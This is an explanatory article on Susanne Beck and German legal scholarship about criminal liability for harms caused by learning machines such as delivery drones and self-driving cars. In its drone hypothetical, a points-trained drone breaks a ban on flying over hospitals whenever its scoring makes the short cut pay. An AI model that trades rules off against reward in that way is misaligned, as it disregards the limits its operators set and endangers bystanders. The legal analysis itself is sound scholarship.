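# Susanne Beck in the German criminal-law debate on intelligent agents

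## Susanne Beck, her colleagues and the rules they argue about

Susanne Beck, born in 1977, is a professor of criminal law at the University of Hannover in Germany. Since 2009 she has written about machines that learn and react by themselves, and about whom the criminal courts should hold responsible when such a machine injures or kills someone. Lawyers in this debate often use the term "intelligent agent" for any machine or program that interprets data, learns from it and reacts without a human directing each step, including search engines and self-driving cars.

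After such an accident, a civil court mainly has to decide who pays, which can be a company or an insurer. A criminal court has to decide whom the state may blame and punish. Many other countries punish companies as well, but Germany punishes only human beings, as Beck noted in *ロボット工学と法* (2016), a lecture on robotics and law that she gave in Japan. A German prosecutor therefore has to pick out individuals among the programmers, manufacturers, sellers and users, and prove what each of them did wrong.

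### Career and main works

According to *Susanne Beck*, a short biography from the Karlsruhe arts centre ZKM, Beck studied law in Würzburg and at the London School of Economics and took her doctorate in 2006 with a thesis on stem cell research and criminal law. She then worked in Zhuhai in China. From 2008 to 2012 she was a research assistant in Würzburg at the chair of the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, where she began to publish on robots.

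In 2013 she completed her habilitation, the second large thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors. It was called "Strafrecht und Kollektive" (criminal law and collectives), with a subtitle about how collective processes change criminal responsibility. That year she also took over the Hannover chair, which covers criminal law, criminal procedure, comparative criminal law and legal philosophy.

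Both theses bear on her work about machines. Writing on stem cells means asking what entitles a living thing to legal protection. Beck extended that question to machines in her slides *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* ("sense and nonsense of questions of status"), where she set the debate about them beside those about animals, embryos and companies. The title of the habilitation points to a difficulty that robots make worse, which is that a criminal court has to judge each person separately even when many contributed to one result.

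An early article on robots appeared in the law journal *Juristische Rundschau* in 2009. In 2012 Beck edited *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* ("Beyond Human and Machine"), a wide-ranging collection on ethical and legal questions about robots, artificial intelligence and cyborgs. One contributor wrote about the free will of robots using the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, and another discussed whether a machine could bear civil liability and pay from its own fund.

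Her later texts keep closer to criminal law. The subtitle of Beck's *Intelligent agents and criminal law* (2016) lists negligence, diffusion of liability and electronic personhood, a proposed legal status under which a machine could itself hold rights, duties or assets. The word "diffusion" also appears in the titles of her *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020) and *Diffusion individueller rechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit beim Einsatz lernender Systeme* (2023). It means that so many people and machines contribute to a harm that the law can hold no one responsible for it, and it is probably the idea readers most associate with her.

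### The Würzburg research centre and its book series

In the spring of 2010 Hilgendorf and the robotics engineer Klaus Schilling started a project on robotics and law in Würzburg, with 200,000 euros from the German Research Foundation. Beck was one of the researchers. Universität Würzburg's news item *Rechte und Pflichten von Robotern* (2010) opens with an example of the cases they had in mind. An elderly man with a walking disability lets a self-steering wheelchair take him into town to shop. On the way it swerves around an obstacle and brings down a cyclist, who suffers severe head injuries. The example raises the question of whether the man, the manufacturer or the programmer is responsible.

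Beck later told her Japanese audience that the Würzburg group could insure its own robotic wheelchair only as a moped, because no category fitted. The group mainly wanted to point out the problems and start a discussion, and she did not promise a catalogue of laws at the end of the project.

The Forschungsstelle RobotRecht, a research centre for robot law, grew out of this project, also in 2010. It consists mostly of about ten doctoral students under Hilgendorf, who had written a thesis on the criminal liability of manufacturers. Beck, Kusche and Valerius (2020), in *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht*, call it the first institution of its kind in Germany, though they were writing for its tenth anniversary and pride may have influenced the claim.

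The centre began with questions of approval and liability, and returned to the wheelchair in a European project on mobility in old age. It soon took up automated driving as well, working with Audi from 2013 and with Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler in an EU-funded project. Hilgendorf also sat on the German transport ministry's ethics commission for automated driving. The centre's stated aim is to develop the law in a way that favours innovation and, where necessary, sets limits on technology. Several firms whose liability its members study are also its research partners, which is relevant when judging the members' views on how strict the law should be with manufacturers.

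Hilgendorf and Beck edit the book series "Robotik und Recht", published by Nomos. Beck's 2012 collection was the first volume, and the 2020 anniversary book was the twentieth. The ninth, *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (Gless and Seelmann, 2016), collected papers from two meetings in Basel and thanked Beck and Hilgendorf for including it in the series. Some of its contributors looked back to Roman law, under which a slave could act independently but generally could not hold rights and duties, so jurists had to decide when the owner was liable for damage the slave caused.

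### Gless, Weigend and Simmler

Sabine Gless (also spelled Gleß) is professor of criminal law and criminal procedure in Basel. Her own chapter in the Basel volume, whose title translates as "My car was speeding, not me!", deals with highly automated driving. Thomas Weigend headed the institute for foreign and international criminal law in Cologne when he and Gless wrote their article on intelligent agents, and he co-wrote a well-known textbook on German criminal law. Monika Simmler, a Swiss criminal lawyer, wrote "Roboter in der Verantwortung?" (2017) with Nora Markwalder. Yuan's *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt* (2018) cites Simmler and Markwalder beside the pages on which Gless and Weigend ask whether a machine could be an offender.

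In *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (2014), Gless and Weigend wrote that civil lawyers had already taken up the question of liability for intelligent agents, while the discussion in criminal law was still at its beginning. Hilgendorf had said much the same four years earlier. Gless and Weigend name one exception in a footnote, Beck's 2012 collection.

They also cite her own writings in nine of their 113 footnotes. They cite her on the legal status of machines and on whether an operator can foresee what a learning machine will do, using an article that had not yet appeared for the second point. They also cite her on diffusion of responsibility, but the cross-reference mistakenly leads to a passage of Kant. They presumably meant a 2014 essay of hers.

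Beck cites Gless and Weigend much less than they cite her. In 2020 she discussed the human act, objective attribution and negligence in turn, much as they had done. She cited a chapter from the Basel volume, Hilgendorf's chapter in her own collection, and Weigend's textbook. She did not cite the 2014 article in that discussion and does not appear to answer it directly. Comparing the two texts therefore means comparing their arguments, including some disagreements that neither side has spelled out.

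### Three classes of machine

Gless and Weigend begin with a dispute over Google's search engine. The wife of a former German president went to court because it completed her name with words such as "escort service". The program had picked up those words from what users typed, and no employee had chosen them. A newspaper concluded that the algorithm was to blame.

Gless and Weigend divide machines into three classes according to how they work, to identify which ones raise a new problem. A pocket calculator is a simple, closed system because the developer has fixed what data it can take in and what it does with them. An automatic lawnmower is an open system. Its sensors pick up varied data from the outside world, but it processes them by rules that the developer has fixed and that it cannot change. An intelligent system takes in large amounts of data, interprets them by looking for patterns,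 reacts to the result on its own, and stores what it has gathered for later decisions. A search engine does this in a simple way when it records which suggestions people accept, and a self-driving car does it in a very complex way when it crosses a busy junction among human drivers.

One can in principle trace a harmful result from the calculator or the lawnmower to a rule that somebody wrote, but this often fails with an intelligent system. The developer of a self-driving car cannot predict with certainty how it will react in a given situation or fully reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Gless and Weigend write that it may take a series of accidents before the engineer finds out that the car misses right-of-way signs in a certain light. They add that this lack of control is inseparable from the machines' usefulness, since people want them for situations that nobody has planned.

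Some programs fall between the lawnmower and the car. A program may learn from millions of images before it is sold and then stop learning. That makes it similar to the lawnmower, but it follows rules that no developer wrote. Gless and Weigend concede that computer scientists disagree about what makes a machine an intelligent agent. Their classes are meant for legal use, so the useful test is whether a human could have known what the machine would do.

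In her 2016 lecture, Beck adopted the Japanese robot association's broader definition, which includes even devices that a person operates directly. Within that group, however, the machines that interest her are close to the third class. She picks out three features. First, many people shape the machine, some of them after the sale, so it may end up quite different from what left the factory. Second, it makes decisions based on what its sensors detect. Third, machines will increasingly exchange information, so a mistake can spread from one to the next.

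### The steps of criminal liability

German lawyers check criminal liability in a fixed order, and much of the argument about machines is about the step where this check stops working. In an example without a machine, a woman puts a heavy flower box on the rail of her third-floor balcony without fastening it. At night a gust blows it down, and it breaks the shoulder of a man on the pavement.

A court first looks for a human act. Putting the box on the rail is one, because the woman moved her body by her own will. Had she fainted and knocked the box over as she fell, there would be no act. (Failing to do something can count too, but only if the person had a duty to step in.)

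The next question is causation. The man's shoulder would not be injured if the box had not been on the rail, so her act is a cause. But this test also makes the shop that sold her the box a cause, and nobody wants to prosecute the shop.

To narrow down who is responsible, the court applies objective attribution, asking whether the harm counts as a particular person's doing. This usually means that she created a danger the law disapproves of and that the harm resulted from that danger. Here it did, because the duty to fasten flower boxes exists to guard against the wind. If a guest had instead picked up the box and thrown it at an enemy in the street, the injury would be the guest's doing, because the duty to fasten the box isn't meant to prevent attacks.

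Another person's intervention does not always break the link between someone's conduct and the resulting harm. Gless and Weigend cite a German case in which someone left a gun unsecured and another person used it to kill. If the killer fires the gun, the owner may also be liable, since safe storage is meant to prevent exactly that. If the killer uses it as a club, the death does not result from the danger that safe storage is meant to prevent. Lawyers also recognize a general risk of life, for which no one is responsible, such as when a falling branch hits someone walking in a stormy wood. For intelligent agents, the dispute at this step is whether the machine's part in a decision can break the link between the harm and the human who relied on the machine.

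The court then decides whether the woman acted with intent or negligence. If she pushed the box off in order to hit the man, she acted with intent. If she gave no thought to the wind, the charge is negligent injury under section 229 of the German Criminal Code, or negligent killing under section 222 if he dies. She was negligent if she could have foreseen the harm and failed to take the required care. Beck explains that courts typically judge this by what one may expect of a reasonable person from the same social circle, and in technical matters they also look to industry standards.

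Even a well-fastened flower box can fall from a balcony in a hurricane. People accept that small danger because they like flowers on balconies, and a woman who secured her box properly has broken no duty. Lawyers call this a permitted risk. The main question about negligence by the makers of learning machines is how much risk society should permit them to create.

A court would also consider whether the act was justified, for instance by self-defence, which does not help the woman here. The last step is culpability (*Schuld*), the personal blameworthiness that German law requires for punishment. A ten-year-old who put the box on the rail might meet every earlier step but could not be punished, because German law treats children under fourteen as incapable of culpability. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice based this blame on a person's capacity for free and moral self-determination, which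 enables that person to decide for the law and against wrong. The Constitutional Court derives the culpability requirement from human dignity and, as Gless and Weigend point out, holds that even a constitutional amendment cannot alter it, so Parliament could not simply drop it to deal with robots. The functional concept of culpability is less demanding. On this view, society ascribes culpability to offenders to uphold its norms rather than discovering it inside them. Those who can imagine a guilty machine start from this concept.

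The prosecution has to prove its case against a particular person, which is not hard with the flower box but can be with a robot. Beck gives the example of a household robot that misjudges a situation and sets a flat on fire. The cause may be a defect in the machine, a programming error, false information from the user or the robot's own wrong "decision", and it will usually be very difficult to establish which.

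## Can a machine be guilty? The case of the delivery drone

If a prosecutor cannot prove which human made a mistake, one option would be to prosecute the machine. Gless and Weigend test this idea with the example of a drone that delivers parcels. The drone has to reach the customer by 5 p.m. while keeping to noise limits and respecting people's privacy, so its programmers give it detailed rules, such as not flying low over hospitals or penthouses. It gets bonus points for keeping a rule and penalty points for breaking one, with more penalty points for worse breaches. After each delivery, the program adds up the points and adjusts the drone's behaviour to score better next time. A drone that took a short cut over two hospitals would receive a heavy penalty and might take a longer route the next day.

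Suppose the drone flies over several hospitals anyway. It injures nobody but disturbs the patients' rest. Gless and Weigend ask whether the drone could be to blame. They consider whether it can act and whether it can be culpable, as a court would with a human. They then ask whether it could experience punishment, which courts seldom have to ask about human offenders.

People have punished non-humans before. In 1474 a court in Basel tried a cock for laying an egg that people believed would hatch a basilisk, and it was put to death like other convicted animals. Some accused animals had defence counsel. Historians still disagree about the motives. One explanation is that God had given animals a serving role, and punishing an animal that violated this order restored it. Such trials ended with the Enlightenment, and German law now treats animals much as it treats things.

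### Action

On the causal theory of action, any willed movement of the body is an act. The requirement of will is minimal. It excludes reflexes and cases in which someone uses another person's body as an object, for example by throwing B at C. A vacuum cleaner is like B, because a human steers it. Gless and Weigend think that a learning machine is different, because no human controls it at every moment, so the drone can act in this sense. A search engine fits the theory less well, since it has no body to move. This reading is generous. One could also compare the drone's turn towards the hospital to a reflex, since it follows from the sensor data and the program.

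The purposive theory also requires an act to express a will that aims at something. The drone can work out the intermediate steps to its goal, but humans set the goal. The drone would also have to know what it is doing and that its flight affects other people, and Gless and Weigend saw no reason to assume that it does. They concluded that the more self-awareness one includes in the definition of an act, the less able a machine is to meet it.

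### Culpability and the points system

The Federal Court's 1952 formula ties culpability to the capacity for free and moral self-determination. People do not see a parcel drone as having that capacity, so the formula seems to rule out its culpability. Gless and Weigend note, however, that some brain researchers have questioned whether humans have the free will the formula assumes. Even before that dispute, most criminal lawyers had come to treat culpability as something people ascribe to one another. On the functional concept, the culpable person is whoever society identifies as the responsible author of the conflict behind the crime.

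This seems to allow a drone to be culpable, but Gless and Weigend set a minimum condition. The offender must be able to judge its own earlier decisions by ethical standards or, in everyday terms, have a good or bad conscience. If society ascribed culpability to anything it liked, criminal law would no longer serve its social purpose. An offender without a conscience cannot answer a moral reproach, so society can only protect itself, as it does against a wild animal or a person with severe delusions.

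This condition rests on an old idea of what a person is. Gless and Weigend point out that John Locke called a person an "intelligent Agent" in 1690, and that he tied personhood to a consciousness that recognizes its past actions as its own. The drone has a record of its past flights, but it shows no sign of regarding them as its own in Locke's sense.

Still, the points system looks a little like a conscience, because the drone evaluates its earlier conduct on more than whether the parcel arrived. Gless and Weigend accept that blaming the drone could make sense if the points did for a machine what ethical self-assessment does for a human. Lawyers would then have to relax the requirement that an offender be able to understand that the act was wrong. An agent, human or machine, would only need to recognize that certain conduct is unwanted and rate it negatively for that reason.

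The comparison has a weakness that they do not discuss. Suppose the drone earns 50 points for a punctual delivery and loses 30 for flying over a hospital. If it takes the short cut over the hospital to arrive on time, it does exactly what its scoring rewards. The ban affects the drone only by lowering its score. A human courier may also decide that a fine is worth paying, but can still understand that the ban applies. If the drone keeps flying over hospitals, the obvious conclusion is that somebody set the penalty too low.

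In 2014 Gless and Weigend thought that programming machines to make ethical decisions was still a long way off. Machines have since become much better at answering a reproach, and a chatbot can apologize fluently. That alone would probably not have persuaded them that a machine can be guilty. They already mention an online shop that automatically tells customers it is sorry it found nothing suitable. They also describe the Eliza effect, people's unconscious tendency to read human motives into a machine, which is named after an early program that imitated a psychotherapist.

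### Punishment

A court that found the drone culpable would still need a way to punish it. The drone has no money, so its operator or a liability fund would pay any fine. Even if the law assigned the drone money, it could not understand that it owned anything. The court could have the drone destroyed or completely reprogrammed, which outwardly resembles a death penalty, but Gless and Weigend argue that this does not affect a machine as it would a human, as long as the machine has no will to survive. The drone could not understand its destruction as a rebuke, though people might. Extra penalty points would not help either, because the drone already receives them after every bad flight as part of its training.

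Gless and Weigend conclude only that the machines of their time cannot be guilty. They would reconsider if a machine became aware of itself and of the law, and if people could appeal to it ethically and emotionally. They find it quite conceivable that future machines will be able to assess their own conduct morally, or do something equivalent. To be punishable, such a machine would also have to connect what happens to it with moral disapproval of what it did. They expected this to take a long time.

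In a later chapter, *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend still considers it neither coherent nor practical to punish robots at present, though he thinks their "grandchildren" may well be sensitive to moral blame.

### Culpability as something society ascribes

In *Guilty Robots?* (2018), Simmler and Markwalder agree that no robot today can be guilty but object to the reason. Their article is a revised English version of *Roboter in der Verantwortung?* (2017), whose subtitle refers to reopening the debate about the functional concept of culpability. They take that concept further than Gless and Weigend do.

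Simmler and Markwalder argue that nobody can prove a human offender was free to act otherwise, yet courts convict people every day. Courts can do this because people treat each other as free, which makes freedom a social fact even if no scientist can find it in the brain. Simmler and Markwalder say the same about personhood. In law, a person is someone to whom society assigns rights and duties, and the conscience and self-reflection that Gless and Weigend require are also qualities that people ascribe to each other. Simmler and Markwalder therefore think it is a mistake to look for these qualities inside the drone.

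Simmler and Markwalder focus instead on the purpose of punishment, which they see mainly as stabilizing norms. They rely on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between cognitive and normative expectations. Suppose a drone flies over a hospital. If the staff conclude that drones do this and close the windows, their expectation was cognitive, and they have corrected it. If they insist that the drone ought not to have done it and must obey the rule in future, their expectation is normative, and they keep it despite what happened. A crime calls for punishment because it disappoints a normative expectation, and without punishment people might stop relying on the rule.

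Several things would therefore have to change before a robot could be guilty. People would have to accept robots as participants in social life and expect them to adjust their behaviour to norms. A robot's breach of a norm would have to weaken people's trust in that norm, and there would have to be no other way to deal with the conflict, such as blaming a technical fault. Even then, a court would have to establish a guilty mind, but it would ascribe one from outward signs, as Simmler and Markwalder think courts already do with humans.

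Simmler and Markwalder see early signs of such a change. Engineers speak of robots "thinking" and "acting". In a British experiment with a humanoid robot called Bert, people avoided lying to it so as not to hurt its feelings. Most Western countries also convict companies, which are not human either. The experiment is thin evidence, since people can be polite to a robot without wanting to convict it. It also suggests a problem with the whole approach, because Simmler and Markwalder expect people to ascribe responsibility especially to robots that read and show emotions. On their view, a parcel drone, which has no face, might remain a mere device while a humanoid robot with the same software became an offender.

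They do not accept that an offender must be able to feel punishment. A company cannot feel a fine, and criminologists disagree about how far punishment deters individual humans. If punishment only made sense when it affected the offender, they argue, the present system would already be hard to justify. They think punishment works mainly as a symbol addressed to everybody else. Weigend calls their argument probably the most sophisticated one for the criminal responsibility of robots, but he rejects the comparison with companies. A company makes decisions through its managers, who can be deterred, compensate victims and run the firm better afterwards. Today's robots can do none of this, although somebody can retrain them. This answers the comparison well but not the point about symbols, on which Weigend says only that nobody can disprove a forecast, and that "criminal sanctions" seems an old-fashioned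 term for a system with so little room for blame and retribution.

Simmler and Markwalder see three ways forward for criminal law theory. Lawyers can keep the traditional idea of free will, in which case they can prosecute only the humans behind the robot. They can apply culpability functionally, which Simmler and Markwalder consider the most realistic option. Or they can give up the idea of blame and look for another way to keep norms stable, which would be the hardest option but, in their view, the most promising in the long run.

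In a chapter of the collection that Beck edited in 2012, Hilgendorf had already asked whether robots can act culpably. According to Simmler and Markwalder, he argues from the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from usage and definitions, and that a definition cannot be true or false. He considers it an error to say that "culpability" by its nature fits only humans, because this assumes that the word has an unchangeable meaning. Lawyers could therefore define it to cover machines. Simmler and Markwalder also cite him when they suggest that reprogramming a machine, or inflicting something that has consequences for a learning system, could count as punishment.

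His argument removes an obstacle but gives no reason to redefine the word. Simmler and Markwalder agree with him about definitions but think the main problem is how people treat robots.

### Beck and the electronic person

Beck mentions the punishment of machines in only half a sentence of her 2020 article. She lists the people a prosecutor might charge, from the researcher to the user, and leaves out the machine because punishing it is "absehbar politisch unvorstellbar", roughly "politically unimaginable for the foreseeable future". This is a forecast about politics, and she does not say there that a machine cannot act or be culpable. She refers readers interested in that debate to a chapter by Karsten Gaede in a volume she edited with Hilgendorf on rights and punishments for robots.

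Later in the article she gives a deeper reason, objecting that a purely functional criminal law that gives up or reduces individual responsibility would be hard to reconcile with the German legal system. People see themselves and each other as individually responsible, and she connects this with human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects.

Beck still makes some use of functional thinking. She summarizes Günther Jakobs's theory that offenders are culpable if they fall short of what society expects of someone in their role. She also discusses Claus Roxin, who asks whether the offender was able to respond to norms. She concludes from both theories that society cannot expect more of people than they are able to do. She uses the theories to limit the blame on humans who work with machines, while Simmler and Markwalder use Jakobs's theory to ask whether blame could one day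 extend to the machines.

Beck discusses the electronic person in a separate line of work, mainly a 2013 chapter on the advantages and disadvantages of such a status and her 2016 article on intelligent agents. According to Simmler and Markwalder, authors have discussed the status mostly for civil liability, where it would give injured people a new kind of defendant. They report that Beck suggested it in 2016 for criminal law as well. She wanted to accept that an electronic person is different and treat it accordingly, rather than stretch the traditional requirements of individual responsibility to fit a machine. On this account, she was not proposing that the drone could be guilty in the way a human can.

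Suppose the drone drops a parcel on somebody's head. If it were an electronic person with insurance or a fund, the victim could claim compensation without first finding out whether the manufacturer, programmer or delivery company was at fault. But the status would not give the drone a conscience, and others would have provided the money for any fine. Simmler and Markwalder add that lawmakers cannot create guilt by conferring a status. Punishment only works as a symbol if people already regard the offender as a person, so legal status could at most follow from that recognition. They can see the sense of Beck's proposal in Germany, where only humans can commit crimes, but consider it unnecessary in countries that already punish companies, because lawyers there have to apply the usual concepts to non-humans anyway.

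The idea of an electronic person has had little political success. The European Parliament raised it as an option in 2017, but, as Weigend notes, the European Commission left it out of its 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Beck does not mention it in her 2020 article. She considers insurance and collective bodies that would be liable together, which could serve much of the same purpose, and says that they belong in civil and public law. She also doubts that money is enough. After a serious injury, the victim and the public may want a court to confirm that somebody broke a norm, and an electronic person that can only pay would not meet that need.

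### The dispute over Quarck's thesis

Most books on the subject reject criminal liability for AI, both under present law and as a reform, according to Spilgies (2026). His *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a long and hostile review of Quarck's doctoral thesis from Kiel, lists six such books from 2021 to 2025. One is Simmler's 2025 monograph. If Spilgies classes it correctly, she has become more sceptical, since in 2018 she and Markwalder ruled out guilty robots only for the present. Quarck's thesis (2025) takes the other side, as does Möllenbeck's *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("machine criminal law", 2025), which calls for a criminal law for machines.

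According to Quarck, programmers, manufacturers and users are not liable for what a self-learning machine does if they have all taken due care, because the remaining danger is then a permitted risk. Several authors doubt that this liability gap exists. Quarck argues that the law cannot tolerate such a gap, because people would lose trust in norms if harmful conduct had no consequences. He therefore wants to make AI punishable as an electronic person once it matches human abilities, either by reforming the criminal code or by creating a separate code for AI.

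Spilgies objects that Quarck presupposes what he has to prove. A harmful event creates a need for punishment only if it damages a norm, and a robot can damage a norm only if people already regard it as someone who can defy one. Spilgies says Quarck's reasoning could equally justify punishing children. The objection seems right, and Quarck's own thesis supports it. When he criticizes the functional concept, he writes that society can feel a need for punishment only where it can ascribe culpability, and that otherwise it is dealing with a mere machine. At the end of the thesis he doubts whether a sanction against an AI would be a criminal punishment and considers preventive measures instead, which is close to what Gless and Weigend recommend for wild animals.

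Spilgies adds in passing that defenders of the functional concept confuse cause and effect in the same way. The charge fits anyone who argues that society must punish somebody to protect its norms and that this somebody is therefore culpable. Simmler and Markwalder sometimes sound like this, as when they write that robots can be criminally responsible if this is useful and necessary for stabilizing norms. But they do not claim that anyone needs to punish a drone today. In their account, a need for punishment can arise only after people have come to expect drones to obey norms. One can check whether people have such expectations without first deciding who is guilty, for example by asking whether the patients, after the flight over the hospital, want someone to repair the drone or hold the breach against the drone itself. Spilgies puts the steps in the same order when he says that robots cannot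 be culpable until people see them as their equals. His objection therefore refutes Quarck's argument but not the main argument of Simmler and Markwalder.

The Basel cock shows a different weakness in Simmler and Markwalder's argument. If the people of Basel really believed that the cock had broken a divine order, and killed it to restore that order, then it was guilty by the standards of their society. Simmler and Markwalder would reply that ascription is not arbitrary, because it has to serve the purpose of criminal law. But the execution may have served that purpose well. Gless and Weigend can say that the court was wrong, because a cock has no conscience, but it is hard to see what grounds Simmler and Markwalder would have for saying so.

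Spilgies is also too certain that people today see only humans as culpable. Weigend cites a 2021 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues that found that a fairly large share of the public supports punishing robots, although many of these people know that it would not achieve the usual aims of punishment. But a wish to punish robots does not show that people regard them as equals, since people also lash out at objects they don't think guilty, such as vending machines.

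## When is the manufacturer negligent? The case of the self-driving car

As long as courts cannot punish the machine, a prosecutor has to look at the people who built, sold or used it. Beck gives an example in her 2020 article. A manufacturer, H, produces self-driving cars, and a programmer, P, is one of the people responsible for them. The licensing office checks a car that P programmed, H delivers it to its keeper, X, and A drives it as a taxi. On one trip A watches a film instead of the traffic. A white lorry stands across the road with the sun shining on its tarpaulin, and the car's sensors do not react. P had not thought of this. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and seriously injures B, a pedestrian on the pavement.

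Beck uses the case to show where the usual test is hard to apply, and she never says whether P or H is guilty. Nobody wanted to hurt B, so the charge would be negligent injury. P wrote the program and H put the car on the market, and B would not have been injured if either had not done so. Whether A was allowed to rely on the car is a separate question about users.

If H is a company, the prosecutor has to find a human defendant, such as the manager who approved the sale or the engineer who signed off the tests. Beck warns that after an accident with many contributors, attention usually falls on a few of them, perhaps because the evidence against them is better or the case attracts publicity. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, treats the company's duties separately from those of the individuals inside it, under the English heading "problem of many hands". This matters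 in the taxi case because P may have done good work on a car that somebody else released too early.

### Could P have foreseen the accident?

P's claim that the white lorry never came to mind is a weak defence, since the test is what P could have foreseen. P can better argue that nobody could have foreseen it, because the car interprets its sensor data by itself.

Gless and Weigend discuss this defence using the example of a car that misreads a slightly dirty give-way sign and injures a cyclist. They say one could conclude either that the operator (their collective word for manufacturers, programmers, sellers and responsible users) is never negligent, because the machine's behaviour was unforeseeable, or that the operator must expect anything. They reject the first conclusion by comparing the operator to a zoo director who lets a tiger out. If the tiger bites a passer-by, the director cannot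 plead that wild animals are unpredictable.

Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) justify the comparison in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* by arguing that people have duties of care towards others precisely because the thing they release is unpredictable. If operators could use that unpredictability as an excuse, nobody would answer for the injury. Gless and Weigend therefore treat every conceivable harm as foreseeable for the operator. Anyone who makes a learning machine can then no longer argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

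The comparison has some support in case law. In 1987 a Bavarian court described an animal as a source of danger because reason does not guide its behaviour and it is generally unpredictable. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, applies this description to learning machines. But a well-tested car might make the street safer, while there is no good reason to let a tiger into the street. Gless and Weigend take this benefit into account when they discuss the duty of care.

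Beck accepts part of their argument, and they cite an earlier article of hers for the view that any harm is foreseeable in principle. Writing in 2020, she agrees that self-driving cars will certainly injure or kill people at some point, and that this is easier to foresee the more autonomous and dangerous a system is. But greater autonomy makes any particular accident harder to foresee. She thinks courts will have to decide whether a defendant must have been able to foresee the specific circumstances or only the abstract possibility that someone gets hurt.

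If the abstract possibility of harm is enough for negligence, everyone who builds or uses such a system runs a high risk of prosecution, and Beck fears that this would paralyse them. She wants courts to consider how probable, large and concrete the harm was in each case.

P would probably fail Beck's test too. The possible harm was grave and not very improbable, since white lorries and bright sunlight are both common. Whether the harm was concrete enough depends on how one describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted this lorry at this angle to the sun, but an engineer could have predicted a large pale obstacle in glare. Beck does not say how exact the description has to be, which is a serious gap because a defence lawyer will choose the most detailed description.

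Beck's test would matter more for an unusual failure. Suppose the car had learned from its trips to mistake one rare pattern of shadows for a clear road. Gless and Weigend would still call the resulting accident foreseeable and then ask whether the manufacturer had taken enough care, while Beck could find it unforeseeable and end the analysis there. In many cases the result would be the same, and Gless and Weigend consider the step at which lawyers limit liability to be secondary.

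### How much care does the manufacturer owe?

People are normally negligent if they go ahead with an act that they can see may injure someone. German courts have developed strict rules for dangerous products, mostly taken from civil law. The leading criminal judgment, from 1990, concerned a leather spray. A manufacturer may sell only products whose safety matches the state of science and technology, and must test them sufficiently first. Gless and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes are unreliable in bad weather. If the manufacturer could have discovered this with proper diligence, selling the car is a breach of duty.

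Applied strictly, these rules could keep some learning machines off the market, because no test can rule out every mistake. To avoid this, Gless and Weigend see no alternative to lowering the standard of care by weighing the risks that the operator creates against the benefit of the technology. They think it would be unfair for society to enjoy that benefit while using criminal law to place the whole remaining risk on the operator. Insurance or strict civil liability could still compensate the victims.

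Self-driving cars could save many lives. Gless and colleagues point out that 3,377 people died in traffic accidents in Germany in 2014, and that human failure caused most of these accidents. If self-driving cars reduce the number of deaths, society has an interest in promoting them. But the 2014 figure does not measure how safe self-driving cars are.

The standard therefore differs from product to product. Gless and Weigend would be more lenient with self-driving cars than with vacuum cleaners and bicycles, which are technically simpler, or with toys and combat drones, which they consider less useful to society. They would allow a manufacturer to sell a sufficiently tested car even if it had on rare occasions stopped suddenly when something unplanned happened. But they insist that tolerance for risks to life and health must be limited, and that the manufacturer must reduce the danger as far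 as possible.

Yuan, whose work Fateh-Moghadam summarizes, distinguishes several typical mistakes in developing such systems. Developers can choose an unsuitable model, select the training data badly or make errors when they evaluate the safety of the results. If the training data for the taxi contained hardly any lorries in bright sunlight, P's team probably selected it badly. If the team tested the car only in cloudy weather, it evaluated the car's safety badly. Fateh-Moghadam regards these as ordinary production errors whose danger developers can usually recognize from the start. Sunshine is common, so a court would probably find P or somebody else at H careless if they had left it out. If the car had passed a thousand well-chosen tests with pale obstacles in glare and then missed this one, the accident would be part of the risk that Gless and Weigend want society to accept.

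### Beck on standards and permitted risk

Beck also wants to leave room for new technology, but she is more worried about where the standard of care comes from. The reasonable-person test helps little when the technology is new, and few industry standards, such as ISO or DIN norms, cover learning systems.

Beck does not fully trust existing standards either. Suppose an internal guideline at H requires tests only in moderate light, because further tests would delay the launch, and P follows it. Beck writes that company guidelines mainly reflect the company's interests, and that some standards come from opaque procedures. Criminal law is meant to strengthen rules that society as a whole accepts, so a rule that protects only one group's interests does not belong in it. On this view, P could not rely on the guideline. Beck concedes in a footnote that lobbyists influence parliament too, but parliament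 at least remains under democratic control.

This is a good reason not to let manufacturers write the standard by which courts judge them, but it is less helpful to P, who needs to know now which tests to run. Beck admits that it is still unclear how society should set a standard of care for a technology whose dangers it does not yet know. A programmer who cannot rely on the few existing standards will find out only in court whether the tests were sufficient.

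Her answer to the question of how much risk to permit begins with the people exposed to it. If a system endangers only those who chose to use it, the risk they accepted can serve as the measure. If it can injure bystanders, society still has to develop a measure, and Beck calls for an open discussion about it. She names three factors that should count:

- the benefit of the system and who receives it,
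- how far the people involved can control it,
- whether they have used every conceivable means of reducing the risk.

She adds that society must permit less risk if the system endangers people who have nothing to do with it. But once society has accepted a technology together with certain dangers, it cannot demand disproportionate safety measures from manufacturers and users.

In the taxi case, H makes money from the car, X can run a business with it and A can watch a film, but B gets nothing from the trip and never agreed to it. The permitted risk should therefore be low. If H could have added at a reasonable price a second kind of sensor that does not depend on the lighting, leaving it out would count heavily against the people who made that decision.

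Beck's factors resemble the weighing that Gless and Weigend propose, but they depend more on how the benefit is distributed. Suppose a self-driving car saves many passengers but kills a few more pedestrians than ordinary cars do. Its total benefit could outweigh its total harm, but Beck would have more reason to object, because the pedestrians bear the added risk while the passengers gain the safety. Neither text gives weights for the factors, so a court could find the manufacturer negligent or not negligent under either one.

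### Monitoring and recall

The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. According to Gless and Weigend, manufacturers must monitor how the product performs, respond to reports of harm at once, warn users and, if necessary, recall the product. These duties apply even if manufacturers did nothing wrong at the start, because they created an increased risk by lawfully selling, partly for their own profit, a machine that nobody can fully control. Gless calls this a dormant duty to act, which takes effect when reports of harmful incidents arrive.

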